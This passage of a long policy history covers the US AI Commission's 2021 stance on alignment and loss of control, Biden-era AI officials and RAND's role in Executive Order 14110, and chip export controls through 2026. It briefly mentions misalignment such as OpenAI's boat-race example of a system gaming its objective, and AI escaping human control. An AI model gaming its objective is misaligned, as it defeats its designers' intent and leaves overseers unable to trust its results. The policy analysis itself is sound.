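or about 90 percent. The result also assumes that the test missions resemble real ones. Interactions between several AI systems make this assumption less safe, because testers may never try the combination that causes trouble. The organisations therefore asked for special attention to such interactions, and for outside reviews by a body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

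They also worried that officers and officials would gain more by fielding a system quickly than by finding something wrong with it, so they proposed rewards for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They asked the National Science Foundation to make safety one of the main subjects of its new AI institutes. They also recommended that the government review its AI directives on a fixed schedule and give them expiry dates, since nobody could be sure how the technology would develop.

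Five months later, the commissioners called for alignment research, which would have pleased the three organisations. But several commissioners already knew the subject, so it is hard to tell whether the comment influenced them.

One of the comment's sources was Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. In *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig argued that complex, opaque and interacting technologies would probably produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". He used "loss of control", a phrase in the report's subtitle, more broadly than AI researchers usually do. In his sense, an armed force can lose control of a technology through an accident or an enemy's interference, without any machine pursuing an aim of its own. The commissioners could accept much of this, and their chapter on autonomous weapons deals with similar dangers.

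Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published work closer to alignment. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (March 2021), by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, included the problem of "specification", or getting a machine to do what its designers really want. In July, Zachary Arnold and Toner published *AI Accidents*, about the harm that unreliable or badly specified systems could do. These papers came too late to shape the Commission's report, but researchers had been discussing their ideas for years, as OpenAI's boat race shows.

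In January 2017, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advised the Pentagon, had dismissed as uninformed the claims that AI posed an existential threat. It described AGI as a small area of research that attracted more attention than its results deserved. The report predated GPT-3, so it was weaker evidence by 2021, but it could still make an official reluctant to ask Congress for money to prevent machines from escaping human control.

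### Why the commissioners went no further

Congress had told the Commission to advance AI, so its members wrote more about how to speed up than about what could go wrong. But the law did not prevent them from considering loss of control. The Future of Life Institute and its partners reminded them that Congress had also asked them to consider AI's evolution and "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology". The mandate's definition of AI included systems "designed to think or act like a human". The mandate therefore explains the report's emphasis better than it explains the missing alignment programme.

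The evidence available at the time explains more of the Commission's position. Researchers had found misalignment in simple experiments such as the boat race, but no model in 2021 could carry out a long series of actions on a computer by itself, and there had been no real counterpart to the agent incidents of 2026. Many specialists also expected general AI to take a long time. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

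That result supports the commissioners' "decades away" as a central estimate. But the same survey gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen within nine years, by about 2025. Military planners routinely prepare for wars they think unlikely, so a 10 percent chance of such a large change is not negligible to them. The commissioners' wording left out the forecast's uncertainty.

Lack of knowledge is an unconvincing explanation for two of the fifteen members. Eric Horvitz had organised a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, as president of the main American society for AI research, and Jason Matheny had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007. Most of their colleagues, however, had made their careers in business, technology or defence. Some also worked for companies that new rules for AI developers might have covered. That would give them a motive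 to prefer research money to regulation, but it does not explain why they asked for so little research on alignment.

It is harder to know whether the commissioners feared sounding speculative, because people seldom write such fears down. They were willing to make bold predictions, writing in NSCAI's draft that AI would "reorganize the world" and that China could become the leading AI power within a decade. But officials were much more used to warnings about foreign rivals than about machines with the wrong aims. The three organisations that wrote in September 2020 seem to have made a similar calculation, since they gave pandemics and climate change far more space than AGI.

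Five years later, one of the commissioners was much more open about the subject. On 18 September 2025, the Future of Life Institute helped hold a forum on AGI and global risk in the US Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) records that participants discussed which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, so the change in what people could say in Washington was partly a response to new evidence. In 2021, thin evidence and the likely reaction of readers had probably both held the commissioners back.

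There is a good case that the commissioners were right to give alignment a low priority. Agencies could take more than a year to approve simple software, and the commissioners had to persuade Congress to fix that. No one could have given the Pentagon a reliable test for misalignment or a regulator a rule that would prevent it. Research was the one obvious thing to fund, and the commissioners did call for it. Better testing offices would also be useful whatever kind of AI came next. If the commissioners had made loss of control their main theme, they might have lost support for all of these measures.

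This case justifies a low priority, but it is weaker as a reason for having no programme. In the January draft, the commissioners offered the reassurance that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise", because the country could see how research would lead to applications before it had to face the full consequences. Yet they also wrote that, five years earlier, few people had foreseen the recent progress in language. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* acknowledged how much remained to be discovered about AI. Someone who took these admissions seriously could accept "decades away" as the best guess and still want insurance against a surprise. Such a programme need not have cost much by the Commission's standards. One percent of the $8 billion a year that it wanted for the Pentagon's AI research would have been $80 million.

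## Commission-era staff in the White House and at RAND, 2021–2024

Jason Matheny, the commissioner who had published a paper on human extinction in 2007, joined the White House in March 2021, the month the Commission issued its final report. He had previously run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, he served under Biden as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a coordinator on the National Security Council (NSC), and a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office. He became president of RAND in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023).

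Most of the officials who worked with Matheny on Biden's AI policy had never worked for the Commission, although his own career suggests a direct link between the Commission and that policy.

### The Commission, CSET and the philanthropies

Critics of Biden's AI policy often treat three groups as one network. The first is the members and staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The second is the researchers at CSET, who studied chips, talent and China, and some of whom helped the Commission. The Commission's *Staff List* names Andrew Imbrie and John Bansemer, who both worked at CSET, among its outside contributors. The third is the people whom philanthropies concerned about AI safety employ or fund. The largest of these philanthropies was Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mostly fund.

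Three of the best-known officials came from CSET:

- *Tarun Chhabra*, a lawyer, had worked at the NSC and the Pentagon before he became a senior fellow at CSET. From 2021 to 2025 he coordinated technology competition with China at the NSC, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*.
- *Ben Buchanan*, a Georgetown professor, led CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. He became an NSC director, a staff post below the senior directors, and then White House special adviser for AI. Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) dates the second post from June 2023 to January 2025.
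- *Saif Khan*, a lawyer with two physics degrees, studied semiconductors at CSET. IFP's *Saif Khan* records that he was also an NSC director, advised the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and became the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI.

None of the three is on the Commission's list of staff and contributors, and neither is Jeff Alstott. Alstott had managed programmes in the intelligence community and then worked at both the NSC and OSTP. He later founded RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy (SCAI, *Jeff ALSTOTT*, 2025).

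Chris McGuire, one of the Commission's directors of research, worked at the State Department and OSTP and was a deputy senior director at the NSC from 2022 to 2024. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, another research director, spent more than two years at OSTP before the National Science Foundation made her its special assistant for AI. Seth Center led the writing of the Commission's final report, according to Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center*. He then advised SCSP, the Commission's private successor, before joining the State Department as deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology. The department assigned him to build the new office, according to its announcement, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command carried. He later became acting envoy. Yll Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, became chief executive of SCSP.

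Matheny belonged to the first two groups and had close ties to the third. He sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in government offices and think tanks, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had studied immigration policy at CSET. Open Philanthropy also gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

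Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan therefore worked at a centre that depended on an AI-safety funder. This is weak evidence of their own views on AI safety, because their work at CSET covered China, cyber operations and chips, which interest many people who have never worried about losing control of AI.

### How officials carried ideas into policy

Former commissioners and researchers can bring their ideas into government by hiring people who share them. Matheny, a former commissioner, hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. The commissioners had complained that agencies rarely used hiring powers like this one, which they already had. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the freedom-of-information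 law.

Officials also influence policy by writing documents that others must approve or carry out. DeBlanc-Knowles, who had worked for the Commission, co-chaired the task force that planned the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers and data for academics much like the one the Commission had wanted. But Congress had ordered the task force's creation before she joined OSTP, so she was carrying out a decision that others had made.

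A third way is to commission research. Officials seldom have time for original analysis, so they rely on existing studies or ask a think tank for new ones. The head of a think tank can influence which questions it will be ready to answer. Matheny had this influence at RAND, where Alstott's centre specialised in technology competition and risk.

Not all former Commission staff brought its priorities to the White House. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan urged Washington in *Foreign Affairs* to worry less about data and more about computing power. The Commission still put talent first the following March. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled that a small group, including Chhabra, Khan and McGuire, arrived at the White House already convinced that computing power was central to AI. McGuire had helped direct the Commission's research, yet he became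 one of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls.

Different sources credit three people with major roles in those controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* says he "crafted and implemented" the administration's technology protection strategy, including all its semiconductor export controls. The Aspen Security Forum credits Chhabra with leading the development of export-control policy, and the news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the controls' key architects. All three descriptions may be fair, since many people work on a large policy, but they don't show what would have happened if one of the three had not been involved.

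Buchanan gave much of the credit to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who listened to the group while the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most of the White House. Buchanan also remembered a colleague telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory, but that government was about practice. By his account, many people had settled the theory by 2020, but getting the agencies to act took until 2022.

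A career record can show that someone was in a position to influence a decision, but showing that they did requires drafts, meeting notes or testimony from people who were there. It also helps to know what the official would probably have done anyway. McGuire, for instance, was a career official who had been the State Department's leading expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, and he might well have reached a senior NSC post without working for the Commission.

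### RAND and Executive Order 14110

In December 2023, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Politico also reported that RAND's staff had been particularly involved in section 4, which covered the safety and security of powerful models. Alstott had the same job title as the scientist Politico described.

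Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the commerce committee, raised the report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND was helping to draft it. A RAND spokesperson described the institute's contribution as initial recommendations for some of the provisions, and also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible if RAND's researchers did the work without Matheny, the institute's president.

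It matters whether advisers supply a draft or only a recommendation, because officials can keep a draft's wording. Policy advice often comes as proposed text, as the Commission's did. But the Commission published its drafts, while the public learned about RAND's from a newspaper six weeks after the order took effect.

As further evidence, Cruz wrote that the order included all six recommendations from *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Alstott had given that testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, about six weeks before Biden signed the order.

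The close match makes it more likely that RAND influenced the order, but it does not show who had the ideas first. The order was so long that officials were probably already working on it by mid-September, and Alstott could have been recommending measures he knew they favoured. The White House and RAND also drew on the same small group of experts. Alstott had worked at the NSC, and Buchanan, the president's special adviser on AI at the time, had been an NSC director.

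RAND's influence was also limited to part of the order. Other passages addressed discrimination in hiring, housing and health care, which had little to do with RAND's work on catastrophic risk. The White House said it was building on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an earlier order on racial equity. Most likely, RAND researchers supplied text or detailed proposals for section 4 and officials used at least some of them. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much of RAND's wording survived, or whether the White House would have written similar rules without RAND's help.

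### The dispute over who paid

Politico had begun its reporting on AI policy staff two months earlier. Its main finding, as Fortune (2023) summarised it, was that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward AI's long-term risks and away from more immediate problems. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which future rules would affect.

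Open Philanthropy listed its grants and Horizon listed its fellows on public web pages, which Cruz's own footnotes cite, so Fortune went too far in calling this influence covert. Outside organisations have also paid for congressional fellows since at least 1973, when scientific societies began doing so. A more serious complaint is that a lobbyist or citizen who met one of the fellows might not know who was paying that fellow.

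A dozen or so people is few compared with the thousand or more whom Buchanan estimates the administration hired for AI work in 2023 and 2024. But that comparison can understate their influence, because a congressional office may have only one person who understands AI, and in some offices that person was a fellow.

RAND had a similar problem on a larger scale. According to Cruz, Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. Cruz also pointed to Matheny's place on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. He wrote in September 2024 as though Matheny were still a trustee, but Anthropic says Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Matheny was still a trustee in October 2023, however, when RAND was advising the White House on rules that would apply to Anthropic.

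Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies from competition. He also accused RAND of helping the administration to censor Americans' speech. The evidence about section 4 does not support this much broader charge. Some Democrats were also concerned about RAND. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST, the federal standards agency. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that they were uneasy about how research from groups such as RAND might affect the agency's work on AI safety.

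RAND generally answers such criticism by citing its procedures. In written testimony to the Senate, Matheny said that RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains its staff to avoid them and discloses who pays for its published research. These rules are less useful for unpublished drafts that researchers give to officials than for published reports, because the public can't check the drafts or who paid for them.

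Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the personnel act to hire AI experts. The newspaper stressed that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, but Buchanan can't have adopted his view about computing power to help the company, because he had published it in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed.

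Donors can still influence policy without changing anyone's mind, because paying people who already agree with them helps those people publish, meet officials and become candidates for government jobs. The Washington Examiner makes the same point and acknowledges that ties to CSET do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

The Commission's side also had private funding, separate from the AI-safety philanthropies that Cruz was criticising. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for EPIC, discussed another Politico investigation, which had found that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid the salaries of some OSTP staff. Schmidt Futures was the philanthropic organisation of the Commission's chairman, who had large investments in AI companies.

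### Posts in 2025 and 2026

Most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks after he left office, and a few joined AI companies, according to Pirate Wires. Buchanan became a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Khan joined the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank. McGuire went to the Council on Foreign Relations and deBlanc-Knowles to the Atlantic Council. Alstott was still at RAND in April 2025 and was also running a technology forecasting programme at the National Science Foundation. In July 2026 Matheny was still RAND's president, and Sella Nevo led its newer Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

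Chhabra became Anthropic's head of national security policy, the move that critics of the revolving door would find most telling. By February 2026 he was also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*, 2026). In Senate testimony for Anthropic, he argued that the Biden administration's efforts to preserve the U.S. lead in AI had not been "decisive or rapid enough" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*).

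Chhabra was speaking for a company that wanted tighter chip controls when he criticised a policy he had helped to lead. His new job gave him a reason to take this position, but he may already have held it. Buchanan, who had gone back to teaching, similarly told ChinaTalk that he would have liked the administration to do more, and faster.

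## Chips and computing power replace talent as the main lever, 2020–2026

In August 2020, CSET published Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. The chip policy that Buchanan and Chhabra later wished had moved faster grew out of the paper's short description of machine learning, which CSET summarized that year: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad included only computing power, algorithms and data, whereas the Commission's stack had six layers with talent at the top. Talent still mattered in the triad because people invent algorithms, but it was now a way to improve one component rather than a component itself.

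Each part calls for a different policy. If algorithms matter most, a government should recruit researchers. If data matters most, the government should gather more and guard what it has. If computing power matters most, the government should pay attention to who can buy chips.

Research on language models favoured chips. The smooth curve linking a model's error to its compute came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that the error, L, fell with training compute, C, roughly as

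L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Halving the error takes about a million times as much compute (2²⁰). This holds only if the developer enlarges the model and the training text in the right proportion. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that most developers had the proportion wrong. They used the same compute to train a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, and the smaller model performed better. Performance therefore depends on more than compute, but nobody has found a comparable curve linking the number of researchers a country employs to the quality of its models.

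The commissioners were closer to Buchanan's view than their ranking of talent suggests. In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), they judged that export controls on algorithms would probably fail because the algorithms were already widely available. But they thought controls on particular hardware could hold back a rival's AI. They focused on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can mass-produce the most advanced chips. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines make somewhat less advanced chips. The commissioners wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption against selling either kind to China.

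The commissioners proposed much less for AI chips themselves. A company selling high-end chips to China would certify that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses, and would report its sales to the Commerce Department every quarter. They warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips would damage American chipmakers. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* called the ability to out-innovate competitors the dominant part of any strategy, with export controls in support.

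The Commission's target of a two-generation lead was also modest. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) quotes the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson, who said that Chinese chipmakers had been two generations behind ten years earlier and five years earlier, and still were. On that account, the Commission was asking Washington to preserve a gap that already existed. But Robert Work, its vice chair, warned in remarks WestExec published in 2021 that the United States could go from two generations ahead to two behind if China absorbed Taiwan.

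### Why chips are easier to control

People can email a copy of an algorithm abroad. Researchers can take jobs in other countries, and a democracy has few acceptable ways to stop them. It can refuse visas to foreign researchers, but then it loses their work.

A rival that wants advanced chips has to buy them or build an industry that can make them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* identified four areas that American companies dominated in 2022: AI chip design, chip design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components of that equipment. By one estimate, Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Every advanced chip factory in the world depended on American equipment, and often on American engineers to repair it on site.

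The quantities also help the government. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that US regulators later used for the largest models. A leading chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a big training run might achieve 40 percent of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

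A smuggler can hide a few hundred chips, but 32,000 are harder to hide because they require a very large building and a power supply, and buying all of this leaves many invoices.

Export controls are much weaker when they apply only to certain customers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. According to CSIS, the centres kept getting the processors through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers. Sellers can check a shipment's destination country more easily than they can check who will be using the chips a year later.

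### The controls of October 2022

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced a more ambitious aim on 16 September 2022 at a summit held by SCSP, the Commission's private successor. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). This aim replaced the Commission's target, which some people in the audience had helped set.

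Sullivan justified this by the number of other technologies that depend on advanced chips. He also argued that export controls could hurt an adversary as well as prevent sales, citing that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced the Russians to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. But officials can't tell when a control has done enough under the new aim, as they could with a two-generation target, because a lead can always be larger. They need some other way to decide what a larger lead is worth to American companies and allies.

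Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It had several parts, and each made the others harder to evade:

- *Chips.* An exporter needed a licence to send China any chip that was above two thresholds at once, about 300 trillion operations a second and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Officials would presume that they should refuse. By requiring both, they could restrict the chips that work together in data centres and leave alone the powerful chips in video game consoles.
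- *Foreign factories.* The same limits applied to chips that a factory in another country made with American software or equipment. A Chinese designer could not get around the rule by ordering from Taiwan.
- *Equipment.* Chinese factories lost access to American tools for making advanced logic and memory chips. For logic chips the line was roughly the 16-nanometre generation, and smaller numbers are more advanced.
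- *People.* American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

The last part was also a talent policy, but the Bureau was using it to withdraw American expertise from China, whereas the Commission had wanted to bring skilled people to the United States.

The Bureau also tightened limits on 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres and surveillance companies, and expected about 1,600 more licence applications a year. CSIS wrote that officials had gone beyond keeping China two generations behind and were trying to push its industry below the level it had already reached. The 2022 rule used the commissioners' preferred chokepoint but went much further than they had advised. They had wanted to slow competitors and had warned against broad chip controls.

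### Whether ChatGPT caused the change

ChatGPT cannot have caused Washington's turn to compute, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, nearly eight weeks after the controls. Nvidia and AMD, the other leading designer of AI chips, knew about the restrictions on their own products by 1 September, when the government's letters to them became public. The triad and the scaling laws were already more than two years old.

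Officials seem to have had large AI models in mind in 2022, before ChatGPT, as well as supercomputers and weapons. The connection-speed threshold makes most sense if they did. CSIS explained at the time that the threshold singled out chips for the data centres that "train and run large AI models". Buchanan's account of a group that arrived at the White House already convinced about compute also supports this reading. The Bureau's stated reasons give some support to the view that officials discovered large models only after ChatGPT. It wrote about nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and mass surveillance, and did not mention language models.

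Other events explain the timing better. Biden had signed a large subsidy for American chip factories into law that August, and the Commission had advised pairing controls with investment. The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown what allied controls could do. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), published two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, examined whether Washington had wasted future leverage over China and how officials had weighed acting alone immediately against taking longer to win allies' support.

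ChatGPT probably did affect later policy. It made the value of AI chips obvious to people who didn't know the research on scaling laws, and by 2025 officials were trying to control trained models as well as hardware.

### From chips to model weights and remote access

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by making versions of its chips for China with slower connections. The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. It now multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each calculation, and required a licence at a score of 4,800. A second test, based on computing power per square millimetre, was meant to catch buyers who combined many smaller chips. Nvidia's published figures show how its products fared:

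| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Connection speed (GB/s) | Score | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 4,992 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 4,992 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; sales allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 15,824 | Presumption of refusal until January 2026, then case by case |

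The Bureau also extended the rules to more products and countries, and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records that the Bureau blacklisted 13 Chinese entities working on advanced chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says the whole series of controls aimed to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac".

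On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its chip export controls to the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips with few limits, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none, and most of the rest received a quota, with a standard of about 50,000 leading chips per country over three years.

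According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the compute behind GPT-3. Executive Order 14110 had used the same number as a reporting threshold. The Bureau left out models whose weights anyone could download because, as the commissioners had argued about algorithms, controlling something freely available achieves nothing. A company can, however, keep the weights of a closed model secret. The commissioners had recognised in 2021 that stealing a trained model gave the thief what was essentially a finished product, but their remedy was better cybersecurity at universities and companies.

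In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Officials said the framework would stifle innovation and insult friendly countries by putting them in the second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the Bureau promised a replacement. The older rules stayed in force, and in May 2026 the Bureau reminded exporters that a Chinese-owned company still needed a licence for advanced chips even if it was located outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

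Trump was meanwhile more willing to sell to China itself. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, but within months agreed to allow them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology if they could buy some of it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider applications for the H200 and comparable chips case by case. Sales were subject to a 25 percent tariff and a limit on volume. Sellers also had to send every shipment to an outside laboratory for testing and list any remote users in China and six other countries. Even with these conditions, this was a large concession, because the H200's performance score is more than three times the 2023 limit.

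The earlier rules left a gap for remote users, because controls on shipments to China do not affect a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre. A new rule covering such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need licences to ship the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

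It is a little unclear who wanted the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stated in the first sentence of *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely credit others for their own regulations, so the Commerce Department may have had doubts about this one.

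Within ten months, the administration had made it easier for Chinese companies to buy American chips and harder for them to rent them. The two decisions are consistent if officials want Chinese companies to buy a limited number of chips under supervision rather than rent an unlimited number without it. They are harder to reconcile with Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

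### How well the lever works

China remains far behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. That figure compares two sites and is not an estimate of China's total share. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) also describes Huawei's output as a fraction of what the American-led industry makes, and argues that Chinese laboratories lack the computing power to serve their models to customers worldwide.

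Critics doubt that a lead in chips will remain a lead in AI, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in a little over two years. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its widely admired V3 model on only about 2,000 chips.

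Supporters of the controls answer that the leader can use the same improvements on ten times as many chips. DeepSeek also relied on American hardware, since it used the H800, another chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 thresholds. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that year that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The supporters' reply is a good one about who leads at the frontier, but it is less reassuring if the worry is some fixed ability, such as designing a cyberattack, because a laboratory that is two years behind still acquires that ability.

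Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. The lowest estimate would be too few chips to matter much, while the highest would be enough for several frontier training runs. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) acknowledges that weak enforcement has limited the effect of the controls. Weak enforcement is probably the easiest problem to fix, since it mainly requires inspectors and better records, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has to compete with other agencies for the money.

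The argument over whether the controls would encourage Chinese substitutes is as old as the controls. Chinese designers had struggled to compete with Nvidia partly because they had too few customers, and a ban on Nvidia's chips would give them more. In 2022 CSIS accepted this reasoning but replied that officials had anticipated the problem by also blocking design software and manufacturing tools. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* objects that the restrictions on tools have likewise given Chinese toolmakers more customers. Chinese factories now avoid American toolmakers as unreliable, and the American companies lose money they would have spent on research. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* answers that Beijing wanted to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before Washington expanded its controls.

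Both can be right, because a country that already wants a domestic industry can come to want it more urgently. China's chip industry shows signs of progress. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. But running a finished model is less demanding than training a new one, and Chinese factories still lack EUV machines, which SCSP considers the main bottleneck.

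Much of that progress relies on the older DUV immersion machines, on which the Commission's plan was tougher than the policy that replaced it. The commissioners had named these machines in 2021 along with EUV and insisted that the allies act together, but Washington acted first in 2022 and negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese afterwards. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, told a House subcommittee in November 2025 that the American system's main shortcoming was its failure to align controls with allies, and gave DUV immersion machines as perhaps the best example (Ball 2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP reached a similar conclusion in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which found that the Dutch company ASML sold most of its DUV immersion systems to China in 2024. The rules barred only certain Chinese companies from buying them.

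*Distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way around chip controls. A laboratory sends a leading American model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Only text crosses the border, but the laboratory gains some of the results of an expensive training run without needing the chips used for it.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An American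 official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

All of these people have a stake in the dispute. If the American official is right, more chip controls will do little until companies can recognise and block the accounts that distillers use. But an imitator still needs chips to train and run its model, and it cannot copy an ability before someone else's model has it. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. This suggests that Moonshot still needs compute, even if it has good distilled data.

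Looking back on the policy in late 2025, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a lead in compute gives the United States time but does not make the country safe. He thought the lead would also disappear without enough electricity, better enforcement and wider government use of AI, which had been the Commission's subject.

### What became of the talent and factory proposals

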